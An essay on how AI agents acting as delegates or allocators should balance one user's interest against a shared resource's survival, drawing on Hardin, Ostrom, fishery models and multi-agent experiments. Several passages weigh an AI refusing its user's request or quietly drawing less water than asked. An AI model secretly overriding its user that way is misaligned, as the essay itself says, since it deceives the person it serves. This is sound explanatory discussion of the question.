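# How AI agents managing common-pool resources should balance individual users against collective sustainability

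## What a common-pool resource is and how people have kept such resources going

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use and that shrinks as they use it. Fisheries, aquifers, irrigation canals, pastures and forests are the standard examples, and an energy reserve shared by several households is a newer one. When users together take more than the resource replaces, it declines, sometimes until nothing is left. An AI agent may act as a delegate, which draws on the resource for one user, or as an allocator, which decides how much each of several users receives. In either role, it has to weigh one user's interest against the survival of a resource that all the users depend on. People have faced that trade-off for as long as they have shared water and grazing land, and researchers have spent about seventy years studying why some groups ruin a resource while others sustain it.

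### Two properties

It is hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, and whatever one person takes, nobody else can have. In a fishery, for example, newcomers are hard to keep out, and the fish they catch are no longer available to others. A private good, such as a loaf of bread, has only the second property. If I eat the loaf, you can't, but the baker can easily keep it behind the counter until somebody pays. A public good has only the first. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) gives radio signals and national defence as examples, since one more listener takes nothing from the others.

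A resource is open access when anyone may take as much as they like and nobody regulates use. The term describes the rules around a resource, so the same fishery can be open access in one decade and tightly governed in the next without any change in the fish. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained that economists had blurred the distinction between shared and open-access resources by treating any resource with several legal users as a free-for-all, on the maxim that "everybody's property is nobody's property". Much of the dispute over whether shared resources are doomed stems from that confusion.

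### A lake with five fishers

A hypothetical lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and five people fish it. Whatever remains after a month's fishing doubles by the start of the next month, up to the 100-ton limit. The stock is the amount of fish in the lake at a given time, and the harvest is the total amount the five people take out in a month.

Suppose the lake starts full, at 100 tons, and each of the five fishers takes 10 tons. The remaining 50 tons double, so the lake holds 100 again next month, and the five can repeat this harvest indefinitely. Fifty tons is therefore the sustainable threshold of the full lake, meaning the largest total harvest that leaves the next month's stock no smaller. Taking less would not make that stock any larger. A harvest of 40 would leave 60 tons, which could grow only to the lake's limit of 100.

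Now suppose each fisher takes 12 tons, for a total of 60. Forty tons remain, and next month the lake holds 80. The fishers can now take only 40 tons a month without shrinking the stock further. They can restore it by taking just 30 tons for one month, which leaves 50 to double back to 100, but they then give up 20 tons that month for the extra 10 they took earlier. If they keep taking 60 instead, the stock falls from 80 to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. They catch 160 tons over the three months, compared with 150 if they had held back, and nothing from the fourth month on.

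Five sensible people might do this because each has to share whatever she leaves in the water. Consider one fisher who could land one more ton after the month's catch has reached 50. If she leaves that ton in the water, it becomes two by next month. But if she expects the five of them to split next month's fish equally, her share of those two tons is only 0.4, so she takes the whole ton today. The other four reason the same way and take theirs. With only two fishers on the lake, she would get back exactly the ton she gave up. A sole owner would get both tons, and would have every reason to wait. None of the five is malicious or confused about biology, and each might sincerely prefer a lake on which all of them held back.

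The calculation assumes that the other four won't change their behaviour, but over many months they may, because they can see what she did and respond to it. Suppose they each take 10 tons a month as long as everybody does, but stop limiting their catch once somebody takes more. The most she can get by cheating is the 60 tons the others leave in a single month, equal to six months of her ordinary share, and after that there is nothing left to fish. If she expects to fish for longer than six months, and cares about later fish roughly as much as today's, it is in her own interest to hold back.

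The threat restrains her only if she expects to stay, the others can see her catch, and she believes they would really react. Carrying it out would also ruin the four who behaved along with the one who didn't. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if all five expect a scramble next month, scrambling is still each one's best reply.

### Gordon and Hardin

The economist H. Scott Gordon came to the problem from fieldwork. In 1951 he surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for a Canadian government board. As Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, recount from his papers, he found that landings had not risen in years although the number of traps and fishermen had gone up substantially. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, turned this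 into a general argument. The model behind it is short:

*P* = *a* − *bL*  *L* = *cEP*  *C* = *qE*  *R* = *L* − *C*

Here *P* is the fish population, which falls from its maximum *a* as the catch *L* rises. The catch depends on the fish population and on fishing effort *E* (boats, traps, days at sea). Each unit of effort costs *q*, so *C* is the total cost, and *R* is what the fishermen have left after paying it, which economists call rent. The constant *b* measures how strongly fishing depletes the stock, and *c* measures how well a unit of effort catches fish.

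Under open access, someone deciding whether to buy a boat looks at what the average boat brings home. The new boat also makes fish scarcer for every other boat, but that loss falls on other people. So boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers its cost, and at that point the rent is zero. Some numbers give a sense of scale. Take a fishery where the first boats out land four times what they cost to run. By Gordon's equations, open access draws in three times as many boats as would give the fleet its greatest profit, and the larger fleet lands only half as much fish again. The whole profit has gone into running the extra boats. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy", he wrote, despite the riches of the sea. (Where some fishers have lower costs than others, Karpoff notes, later economists showed that part of the value survives.)

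One person's restraint does not help here, because others can always enter and take what that person leaves. Karpoff cites a 1919 report on overfishing in Alaska in which two US government biologists made the same point. They wrote that whatever fish a canner spares for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which asks the reader to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal gets nearly the whole benefit, which Hardin scores as +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own part is only a fraction of −1. This is the same calculation as the fisher's 1 ton against 0.4. The herdsman adds the animal, then another, and so does everyone else. Hardin concludes that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He traced the scenario to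 an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that economists usually credit Gordon and his successor Anthony Scott with first stating the theory, and that Hardin mentions neither.

Gordon and Hardin worried about somewhat different losses. On Karpoff's reading, Hardin's tragedy is physical exhaustion of the resource, such as a pasture grazed bare, whereas Gordon's can happen while fish are still plentiful, because people waste effort racing one another to catch them. An AI that monitored only the size of the stock would miss the loss Gordon described.

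Hardin saw two ways out. One was private property "or something formally like it". The other was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, as with taxes or parking meters. The second proposal is hard to square with his story, in which the herdsmen never talk to each other and the pasture has no rules because he stipulated that it was open to all. If people can agree on coercion, the herdsmen may be able to agree on it among themselves before the pasture is ruined.

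### Ostrom's field evidence

Many communities have kept shared resources going, although until the 1980s many scholars assumed that users could not organise themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, checked that assumption against field studies. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes irrigation systems around Valencia, Murcia and Alicante in Spain, irrigation communities in the Philippines called *zanjeras*, and mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan, all of which had governed shared resources over long periods. These cases show that collapse is not inevitable. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom and colleagues, 1999) acknowledges that tragedies have "undoubtedly" occurred, but notes that people have also organised themselves to manage such resources for thousands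 of years.

The specific rules varied with the place, and no one rule was common to all the successful groups. Some divided water by time and others by land. Ostrom summed up the more general features they shared in eight design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collects field studies that show what most of these principles look like in practice.

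1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource begins and ends. In many village fisheries along the coast, the villagers control fishing mainly by keeping outsiders off their grounds.

2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users receive is in proportion to what they contribute. Irrigators in one part of Peru normally get water according to the needs of their fields. When drought threatens, they change the rule so that every household gets a subsistence minimum. In the Andean system that Trawick (2001), in *Successfully governing the commons*, studied, all farmers help maintain the canals, each according to the amount of land they irrigate.

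3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. In the Nishikanbara irrigation district in Japan, the groups of water users at the ends of the canal network revise their own daily operating rules.

4. Monitors check both the users and the state of the resource, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Trawick's farmers water one section of land completely before the water moves to the next. The practice saves water, and it also puts everyone's irrigation on public view, so that watching for cheats costs next to nothing. As for checking the resource, a comparison of four US oyster fisheries found that the two with stock assessments seemed the more sustainable.

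5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations, an arrangement known as graduated sanctions. Lobster fishers in Maine, as the anthropologist James Acheson recorded, often warn an intruder first, for instance by tying a knot of rope around his buoy. They destroy his traps if he keeps coming back.

6. Users have quick, cheap, local ways of settling disputes. Chilika Lake in India shows what can happen without them. In the 1990s people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch, nothing resolved the conflict, and in 1999 it ended in violence in which four people were shot.

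7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules. At Alanya in Turkey, one of the fisheries in Ostrom's book, the fishers draw lots for fishing spots and then rotate among them. They deposit the agreed list with the mayor and the local police, who accept it.

8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance comes in layers. Many traditional irrigation systems have one level of organisation for each level of the canals, from the field ditch up to the main channel.

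The lake example shows how these principles work together. Clear boundaries mean that the same five people will be there next month, so the fish one fisher leaves won't simply go to strangers. Monitoring lets the others know how much she took. If she takes too much, graduated sanctions let them respond without emptying the lake in revenge. Cox and colleagues similarly describe the principles as reducing uncertainty, which lets trust and reciprocity grow. In Ostrom's account, most users are willing to restrain themselves if they can be fairly sure that others will too.

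### Testing the principles

Ostrom derived the principles from a set of cases, so those cases could hardly test them. Cox and colleagues therefore gathered 91 later studies that bore directly or indirectly on the principles. They scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Most of the opposition came from nine purely theoretical studies, which averaged only 2.33, rather than from field data.

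The more informative test used 77 separate cases. For each case, the reviewers recorded whether each principle's conditions were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two. Many case reports left out some details or described them vaguely, so each row below is based on its own subset of cases.

| Condition | Cases | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
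|---|---|---|---|
| Clear user boundaries | 63 | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear resource boundaries | 42 | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits proportional to contributions | 22 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help change the rules | 49 | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 63 | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
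| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap local conflict resolution | 42 | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Outside authorities respect local rules | 51 | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers of governance | 51 | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

In every row, the association is in the direction Ostrom expected, and it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for all but nested governance (p = 0.065). The associations differ a good deal in strength. Having monitors goes with success in 32 of 42 cases, while having monitors who are users, or who answer to users, goes with success in 27 of 28. A comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests why. In one, the households hired and paid the guards and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no oversight of them, and overextraction was becoming a problem by the end of the study. The row on monitors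 who are users or answer to them is probably the most useful for anyone considering an AI monitor, because it suggests asking whom the monitor answers to as well as how much it can see.

Graduated sanctions did comparatively poorly, with 13 successes in the 20 cases where they existed. Writing them into the rules may not be enough. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties in their formal rules, but only the successful one strictly applied them. Some critics argue that a close-knit community doesn't need sanctions. A study of water management in western Zimbabwe found that people there preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus.

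These numbers provide some evidence, but it is weaker than the table suggests at first sight. The cases are ones that researchers chose to study and managed to publish, not a random sample of the world's fisheries and canals. Where an author's account of the outcome was ambiguous or conflicting, Cox and colleagues left the outcome blank. Excluding these unclear cases may make the contrast between success and failure look sharper than it is. The data include plenty of failures (30 of the 63 cases in the first row), but we can't use the review to estimate how often communities succeed.

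The 31 studies that never mention Ostrom's principles supported them slightly more than the 60 that set out to evaluate them, with averages of 3.97 and 3.60, though the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that researchers find the principles because they go looking for them.

Cause and effect are harder to separate. A statistical study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without. The study concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. The reverse could just as easily happen, since a thriving fishery can afford monitors and courts that a failing one cannot. Experiments on punishment and on voting over rules avoid this problem because the researcher decides which group gets which rule, but they take place in a much simpler setting.

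Ostrom worked mainly from small communities, and Cox and colleagues looked only at resources that communities manage. Several scholars they cite doubt that Ostrom's principles apply to larger systems, where users don't know one another and distant markets set the incentives. Outside connections seem to matter even among villages. In Papua New Guinea, fishing communities close to markets had probably overfished their more valuable species, and a study of irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation in those with more links to towns and markets. One likely reason is that people with other ways to earn a living have less to lose if the resource fails.

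Cox and colleagues think some of the principles could plausibly hold at larger scales, including proportional costs and benefits, conflict resolution and participation in making the rules. They acknowledge that they offer no data for this. Members of a village irrigation group know each other by name and can watch each other at the ditch. An AI that divided water or power among a hundred thousand strangers would be far outside the range of these cases, and it is not obvious what it would mean there for the monitor to be accountable to the users.

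## Acting for one user or for the whole group

An AI's obligations to the people who share a resource depend on whether it works for one of them, as a delegate, or for all of them, as an allocator. A delegate might open and close one farm's gate on an irrigation canal, decide when one household draws power from a neighbourhood's shared battery, or submit one research group's jobs to a university's computing cluster. An allocator decides how much water each farm gets this week, how the households split the battery, or whose job runs next.

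A delegate owes its user competent effort and honest advice. It owes everyone else less, but it should at least obey the group's rules and tell the truth about what it has taken. An allocator owes every user the same treatment under a rule they can know in advance, and it owes the group a resource that lasts. So a farmer can reasonably complain if her delegate gives up some of her water without asking, but not if an allocator grants her less than she wanted under a fair rule, correctly applied. Giving one system both jobs is risky. If the company that divides the canal's water also sells a premium agent to the largest farm, the other farms have good reason to distrust the division.

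Ordinary software has done both jobs for years. Scheduling programs share out processor time on computing clusters, and sensor-driven controllers decide when to irrigate a field. Language-model agents are at an earlier stage. Organisations already use them to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some of these agents are starting to deal with agents from other organisations, according to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework funded by Australia's industry department. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, describe a language-model agent that decides each day how much to irrigate a field. Using past weather and soil records from Michigan, Texas and Colorado, they calculated that the agent would have used about 51 per cent less water than the historical schedules. The agent did not control real irrigation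 in these tests, and it managed a single field, with no neighbours drawing on the same source. The evidence on language-model agents that compete for one supply comes from simulated games.

### The case for full loyalty

Suppose ten farms share a reservoir that holds 600 megalitres at the start of a three-month drought, and no water flows in. Each farm's gate can pass up to 30 megalitres a month. Each farm's crop needs at least 10 a month to survive and yields more with extra water. If all ten farms draw 20 a month, the reservoir lasts through the drought. If they all draw 30, it is empty after two months and every crop dies. One farmer tells her AI agent to take the full 30, and no rule forbids it.

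The argument that the delegate should simply do so has three premises:

1. The user is entitled to whatever the rules permit.
2. The delegate is there to get it for her.
3. The other users have delegates of their own to look after them.

This division of labour has much in its favour. The farmer knows that her agent acts for her, and nobody appointed it to redistribute her water. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) includes something similar in its definition of a society of AI agents. Each agent must be able to pursue its own or its user's interests when these conflict with the wider system's, while the platform that hosts the agents supplies the rules.

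In the drought, though, the farmer's entitlement is weak because the irrigation district never wrote a drought rule. Without one, the reservoir is open access for the summer, and the other nine farmers have the same claim to the water as she does. If the district had considered the matter and granted each farm 30 megalitres, she would have a real claim to them, and her delegate should not question it. The district may also lack a rule only because nobody needed one before. A farmer who has to drive out and turn a wheel will not take the maximum every day, but software can, so a custom that worked when farmers did this by hand may fail once software does it for them.

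The farmer asked for 30 megalitres, but presumably she wants a harvest, and a delegate that serves only the request can defeat its purpose. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini Pro played a resource game under instructions to maximise their gain in the current round and ignore the future. They settled at the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. In the reservoir example, this means all ten gates are opened and all ten crops are dead two months later. A loyal delegate would at least work this out and tell the farmer. She might still want the 30 megalitres, because her own restraint won't save the reservoir if the others carry on.

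Some people who depend on the reservoir, such as those in a village downstream, may not have a delegate, and next year's farmers certainly don't. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that agents acting for well-resourced users will keep monopolising scarce things such as appointment slots. Even if all ten farms have equally good delegates, a tolerable result isn't guaranteed. Two lawyers can each fight for a client because a judge decides the case, but nobody has that role at the reservoir.

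### When every user has a capable agent

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a version of the idea that better agents will reach a sensible arrangement by themselves. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at once, depending on the experiment. Each ran on a language model of 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In every round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. Its model predicted how many agents would try, based on the numbers from recent rounds, and that prediction weighted a random choice between the two moves. If more agents tried than the resource could serve, the system overloaded, and those who had tried lost a point while those who had held back gained one. In rounds without an overload, the scoring was reversed.

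Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent flipped a coin weighted so that average demand equaled capacity. The more sophisticated populations added learning from past results, then a mixture of different models, and finally the ability to sense and join groups of similar agents. "Intelligence" in the paper's title refers to these additions, not to model size, which the experiment did not compare. The three populations with mixed models played 500 rounds from each of 20 random starts at every capacity.

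When the resource could serve more than about half the agents, the mixed populations that learned did best and hardly ever overloaded the system. Below that level, the coin flippers did best. With room for just one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the system in 91.5 per cent of rounds, compared with about 26 per cent for the coin flippers, as calculated with the binomial formula. Even under scarcity, though, more sophistication sometimes reduced overloads. When the resource could serve two agents, agents that could sense groups overloaded it about 12 percentage points less often than agents that learned without sensing them.

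But the coin flippers had a considerable advantage. Johnson set their coins' odds to the ratio of capacity to agents, so their average demand matched capacity from the first round. This amounts to a limit imposed from outside, whereas the other agents had to find the right level through forecasts and feedback. The experiment is therefore better evidence for setting limits than against building clever agents.

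Johnson also stresses that some agents did well while the system failed, winning 84.2 per cent of rounds when the resource had room for only one agent. But under this scoring, an agent that never tried to use the resource would have won 91.5 per cent, so the high scores don't show that agents gain by grabbing it. The resource's capacity also returns in full every round, so the game is more like a charging station than a reservoir.

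*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a related experiment with commercial models. In 43 runs, groups of three or four agents, each told to maximise its own total score, shared a system with capacity for only one or two of them. Larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku. Agents choosing at random with suitable odds would have overloaded it in 26 to 31 per cent of rounds in the two set-ups for which the paper calculates this. Mori and Johnson caution that they did not fully control the comparison between large and small models, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Still, their explanation that agents reasoning alike from the same history tend to make the same move at the same time is plausible. The same could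 easily happen on a canal if two or three companies supply most of the delegates.

### The case for restraint

The farmer's full draw uses up water that ten crops will need in the third month, and her delegate has the data to predict this. Most people would think badly of a human farm manager who ignored the shortage, and it is hard to see why ignoring it should be acceptable when software controls the gate. A developer who trains a model to take less water can also accomplish more than a farmer who decides to take less, because the training affects every gate the model operates.

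A delegate that holds back alone gets less than the others and doesn't save the resource. Suppose one farmer's delegate draws 20 megalitres a month while the other nine draw 30 each. After two months she has given up 20 megalitres, which is all that remains in the reservoir, and an equal split returns only 2 of them to her. Her crop dies with everyone else's, and she has had less water than they have. An Alaskan canner who spared fish for spawning had the same problem in 1919.

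The outcome is better if five of the ten delegates run on a model that holds back. A hundred megalitres then remain for the third month, which is 10 for each farm and just enough to save every crop. This assumes the farms split that water equally, which is optimistic when five of the delegates have been taking all they can. Even with an equal split, the farms whose delegates never held back receive 70 megalitres each over the season, while the others receive 50. Farmers will notice the difference, and some will switch to an agent that doesn't hold back. If even one of the five restrained farms switches, the water left for the third month can't save all ten crops. A developer that trains its model to hold back may therefore lose the customers it needs for that restraint to work.

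The natural reply is to set the limit at the reservoir and apply it to everybody. If no gate passes more than 20 megalitres a month, each delegate can serve its own user fully and the water still lasts. The delegates no longer need to agree or trust one another. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that platforms impose caps or priority queues on agents that monopolise scarce slots.

Mímir shows how to enforce such a limit so that a language model cannot change it. The model proposes an amount of water, and a separate numerical program calculates how much more the soil can hold after the expected rain and reduces any proposal above that amount. This limit prevents waterlogging in the field and does not protect neighbours, but a reservoir quota could work the same way.

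This reply seems right to me, but somebody has to be able to set the limit. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents by how much common governance they have. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can impose a cap by itself. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them controls the whole, and their incentives may conflict. Open environments have no central authority, so any governance has to emerge from many separate bodies. An irrigation district with meters on every gate is well placed to impose a quota. The delegate's own conduct matters most where a quota is hard to impose, as when farmers pump from an unmetered aquifer under three jurisdictions.

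### What a delegate should do when there is no limit

A delegate should at least tell its user the likely result of her request. In the drought, it would tell her how large the stock is, how fast it is falling, and that at the present rate nothing will be left in the third month. This hardly burdens her and leaves the choice with her. The delegate can also offer to approach the other nine delegates and propose that each farm draw 20 as long as the others do. Such a conditional offer avoids much of the out-extraction problem, provided that the farms can check one another's draws, and it serves the farmer as well as the group.

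A delegate can also start from a lower amount, say 20 instead of 30, and let her change it. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested how much a starting figure matters to human players. They analysed the choices of 412 people who played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round a player took between 1 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. Someone who took *x* tokens while the group took *X* in total earned

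*x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*)

so each token was worth less the more the group took. If all four took 11, each earned 13.2. If one of them took 23 while the others stayed at 11, that player earned 20.7 and the others 9.9. If all four took 23, nobody earned anything.

For the first five rounds, some groups saw 11 already filled in as their choice, some saw 23, and some saw no number. Players could change the default. They took 15.12 tokens on average with the low default, 15.93 with no default and 18.78 with the high one. The low default made a significant difference only in the first two or three rounds, while the high default's effect lasted all five. The differences disappeared once the defaults were removed, and all three averages were then between 16.3 and 16.9.

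If every player had taken the average amount, a round would have paid each of them about 11.9 with the low default, 11.3 with no default and 7.9 with the high one. The low default therefore raised the group's earnings very little, while the high one reduced them by nearly a third. The high default also led people whom an earlier test had classified as cooperative to take more than they otherwise would. The clearest lesson for designing delegates is probably that they should not start at the maximum. Starting low is still worth doing, but it is a weak substitute for a limit.

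This result may not hold elsewhere, because the pool in the experiment refilled completely every round and the default was just a number in a menu. An agent that gives a reason for its lower figure might persuade people for longer, or it might annoy them. Either way, it should say that it has started low. A delegate that quietly drew 20 after the farmer asked for 30 would be deceiving the person it works for.

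The delegate's remaining option is to refuse. If the full draw would leave the village downstream without drinking water, the delegate should decline to open the gate, even though no rule forbids the draw, much as a decent employee would. The case for refusing is much weaker in an ordinary shortage among ten farms. The delegate's forecast may be wrong, the farmer may have obligations it hasn't been told about, and she can usually open the gate by hand anyway. Refusing also substitutes the agent's judgement for hers on a matter that the ten farmers ought to settle among themselves.

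### What the developers' written rules say

Most delegates will run on a model trained by a company, and that company's general rules will shape what happens when a farmer's instructions leave a question open. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works for "as well as to society", while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. These aims do not settle what should happen when the farmer's interest and society's diverge. But Anthropic also compares Claude to a person who has good values and is extremely good at their job, which suggests acting something like a good farm manager who works hard for the owner, warns her about the third month, and won't cut off the village.

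OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organised around five values. One is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. Two others concern third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social norms. So if farmers in the district customarily share a shortage equally, the model should take that custom into account.

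The Spec discourages a model from going further by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes passages in which OpenAI asks the model to raise consequences that the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The passages add that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Mowshowitz also notes that controlling side effects has become a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override, though the change may make little practical difference. Presumably the farmer could therefore tell her delegate to disregard her neighbours' shortage, as long as the draw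 broke no law and crossed none of OpenAI's firm safety boundaries.

The two companies' approaches probably lead to the same behaviour on informing the user, but they are more likely to differ on refusal. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. An agent guided by character has more room to refuse a harmful draw that no rule covers, but also to refuse one it wrongly judges harmful. Both approaches describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

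An allocator fits less neatly into either scheme. In OpenAI's arrangement, developers direct an application and users direct the work within it. If all ten farmers count as users of an allocator, they will give it conflicting instructions. If none of them do, the irrigation district directs the allocator and the farmers are only people its decisions affect. Anthropic notes that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, and an allocator might well run on one of those. A district that wants its allocator to treat the ten farms fairly will have to define fair treatment in its instructions.

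## How much can be taken without running the resource down

An irrigation district has to know how much water is available before it can divide it fairly. That was easy for the reservoir in the drought, because no water was flowing in. But most common-pool resources regrow, at a rate that depends on how much the users leave behind.

### The largest repeatable harvest

The lake with five fishers doubled whatever they left in it, up to a fixed limit. Real fish populations slow down more gradually as food and space run short. Biologists often describe this with the logistic rule:

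regrowth = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

Here *S* is the stock, *K* is the largest stock the lake can support, and *r* is the growth rate of a tiny stock with plenty of room. The first part, *rS*, rises with the number of fish available to breed. The part in brackets falls towards zero as the lake fills. Regrowth is therefore slow when fish are scarce or the lake is nearly full.

The rule is equivalent to (*r*/*K*) × *S* × (*K* − *S*). The factors *S* and *K* − *S* always add up to *K*, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Regrowth is therefore fastest at *S* = *K*/2, where it is *r* × *K*/2 × 1/2, or *rK*/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that users can repeat indefinitely.

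In a lake with *K* = 100 tons and *r* = 0.4 a year, a stock of 50 tons adds 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 tons a year, so the fishers can take 10 tons every year. At either 20 or 80 tons, the fish add only 6.4 tons a year. At 100 tons they add nothing, so any lasting harvest requires keeping the stock below its natural maximum.

### Why the maximum is a risky target

Suppose the fishers hold the stock at 50 tons by taking 10 a year, and then one year nothing regrows. They still take 10 tons, so the stock drops to 40, where regrowth is 9.6. If they keep taking 10, the stock shrinks by 0.4 tons the next year and by a little more each year after that, because a smaller stock regrows less. After ten years the lake still holds about 34 tons, so the decline might not alarm anybody. After twenty years it holds about 10 tons, and the fishers empty it in the 22nd year.

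Misjudging the stock does the same damage. If the lake holds 40 tons when its manager believes it holds 50, a harvest of 10 starts the same decline even without a bad year. Overestimating *K* by a tenth is worse, since the manager will then allow a harvest of 11, which the lake cannot replace at any stock level. New Zealand made a similar mistake with orange roughy, a deep-sea fish. Managers set early quotas on the assumption that it was fairly short-lived and bred quickly. By the time biologists learned how slowly it breeds, fishing had largely depleted the stocks.

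A safety margin requires a fairly small sacrifice by comparison. Suppose the fishers take 9 tons a year instead of 10, giving up a tenth of their catch. Regrowth equals 9 tons at two stock levels, about 34 tons and about 66. Between those levels, the fish add more than 9 tons a year, so the stock climbs towards 66. Above 66, it falls back. From 66 tons, the stock could go three years in a row without regrowth and still recover.

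Users could also take a fixed share of the stock instead of a fixed tonnage. A fifth of 50 tons is 10. If the stock falls to 40, they take 8 while the fish add 9.6, so the stock recovers without anyone revising the rule. Mistakes also do less damage. If a manager always overestimated the stock by a quarter, users would take 25 per cent of it, and it would settle at 37.5 tons with a yearly catch of 9.4. An AI allocator with regular readings could easily apply such a rule. But users' allocations would fall immediately in every bad year, and a farm that needs 10 megalitres of water to keep its crop alive might receive only 8.

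### When an owner would run the resource down

A sole owner of the lake has no rivals to race, but she may still prefer fish now to fish later. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the value of a gain for each round it is delayed. At a factor of 0.95, a ton next year is worth 0.95 of a ton today, and a ton ten years away is worth about 0.6.

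If the owner leaves one more ton in the water, next year she has that ton plus whatever it adds to regrowth, which is roughly *r*(1 − 2*S*/*K*). Leaving it pays only if

discount factor × (1 + *r*(1 − 2*S*/*K*)) ≥ 1

In the lake with *r* = 0.4, an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep about 43 tons in the water and catch 9.8 a year, so her impatience hardly matters. If the lake instead held a species that grew a tenth as fast, with *r* = 0.04, an extra ton left in the water would add at most 0.04 tons by the next year. Because 0.95 × 1.04 is less than 1, she would always be better off taking that ton now. Starting from a full stock of 100 tons, she could take 50 at once and 1 ton every year after that, but she would value that plan at 69 tons today, less than the 100 she could get by taking the whole stock immediately.

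The mathematician Colin Clark made this argument about slow-growing animals such as whales. In a 1973 article quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), he complained that economists had concentrated on competition between fishers and "largely overlooked" what a corporate owner might do. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988) adds that if a species cannot recover below some minimum number, a sole owner, however patient, may profit most by finishing off a stock that is already small enough. This is a good reason to set limits before a resource is badly depleted.

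These calculations leave out the higher cost of catching scarce fish. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, examined four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy. In all four, the stock that gave the largest discounted profit was larger than the stock that gave the maximum sustainable yield.

An AI told to maximise an owner's long-run profit might protect one resource and empty another, depending on growth rates and costs. Where many users share a resource, they may be able to sustain it without being entirely selfless. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* (von der Osten, Kirley and Miller, 2017) simulated agents that learned how much effort to put into harvesting a resource with logistic regrowth. Agents whose objective was mostly profit, but partly the state of the resource, learned to sustain it, while those whose objective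 was only profit ran it down. If the users want the resource to last, giving the AI a minimum stock to maintain is safer than relying on the pursuit of profit to protect it.

### Whether an AI may discount later users

An allocator that discounts future harvests is often trading one person's harvest against another's, whereas a fisher who prefers a ton today to a ton next year gives up her own fish. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, a ton for somebody fishing fifty years from now counts for about 0.08 of a ton today. Critics of discounting object that birth date is no better a reason than birthplace to give someone less weight.

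Later users may never arrive, because the village empties or a disease kills the fish first, so weighting their harvest by the chance that they will exist seems fair to them. Money from today's harvest can also earn a return, so later users might prefer the proceeds to the fish. But this helps them only if they receive the money, which a company that liquidates a fishery will normally pay to its shareholders.

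A more troubling objection is that refusing to discount the future can ask too much of people alive now. If every future year counts in full, a tiny permanent gain outweighs any finite sacrifice, and a manager who applied this rule strictly could leave today's users with almost nothing in order to make all later harvests slightly larger. Discounting is a clumsy way to solve this problem. An irrigation district can treat later farmers as equally important and still protect present users if it guarantees them a minimum amount of water and sets a level below which nobody may draw down the reservoir.

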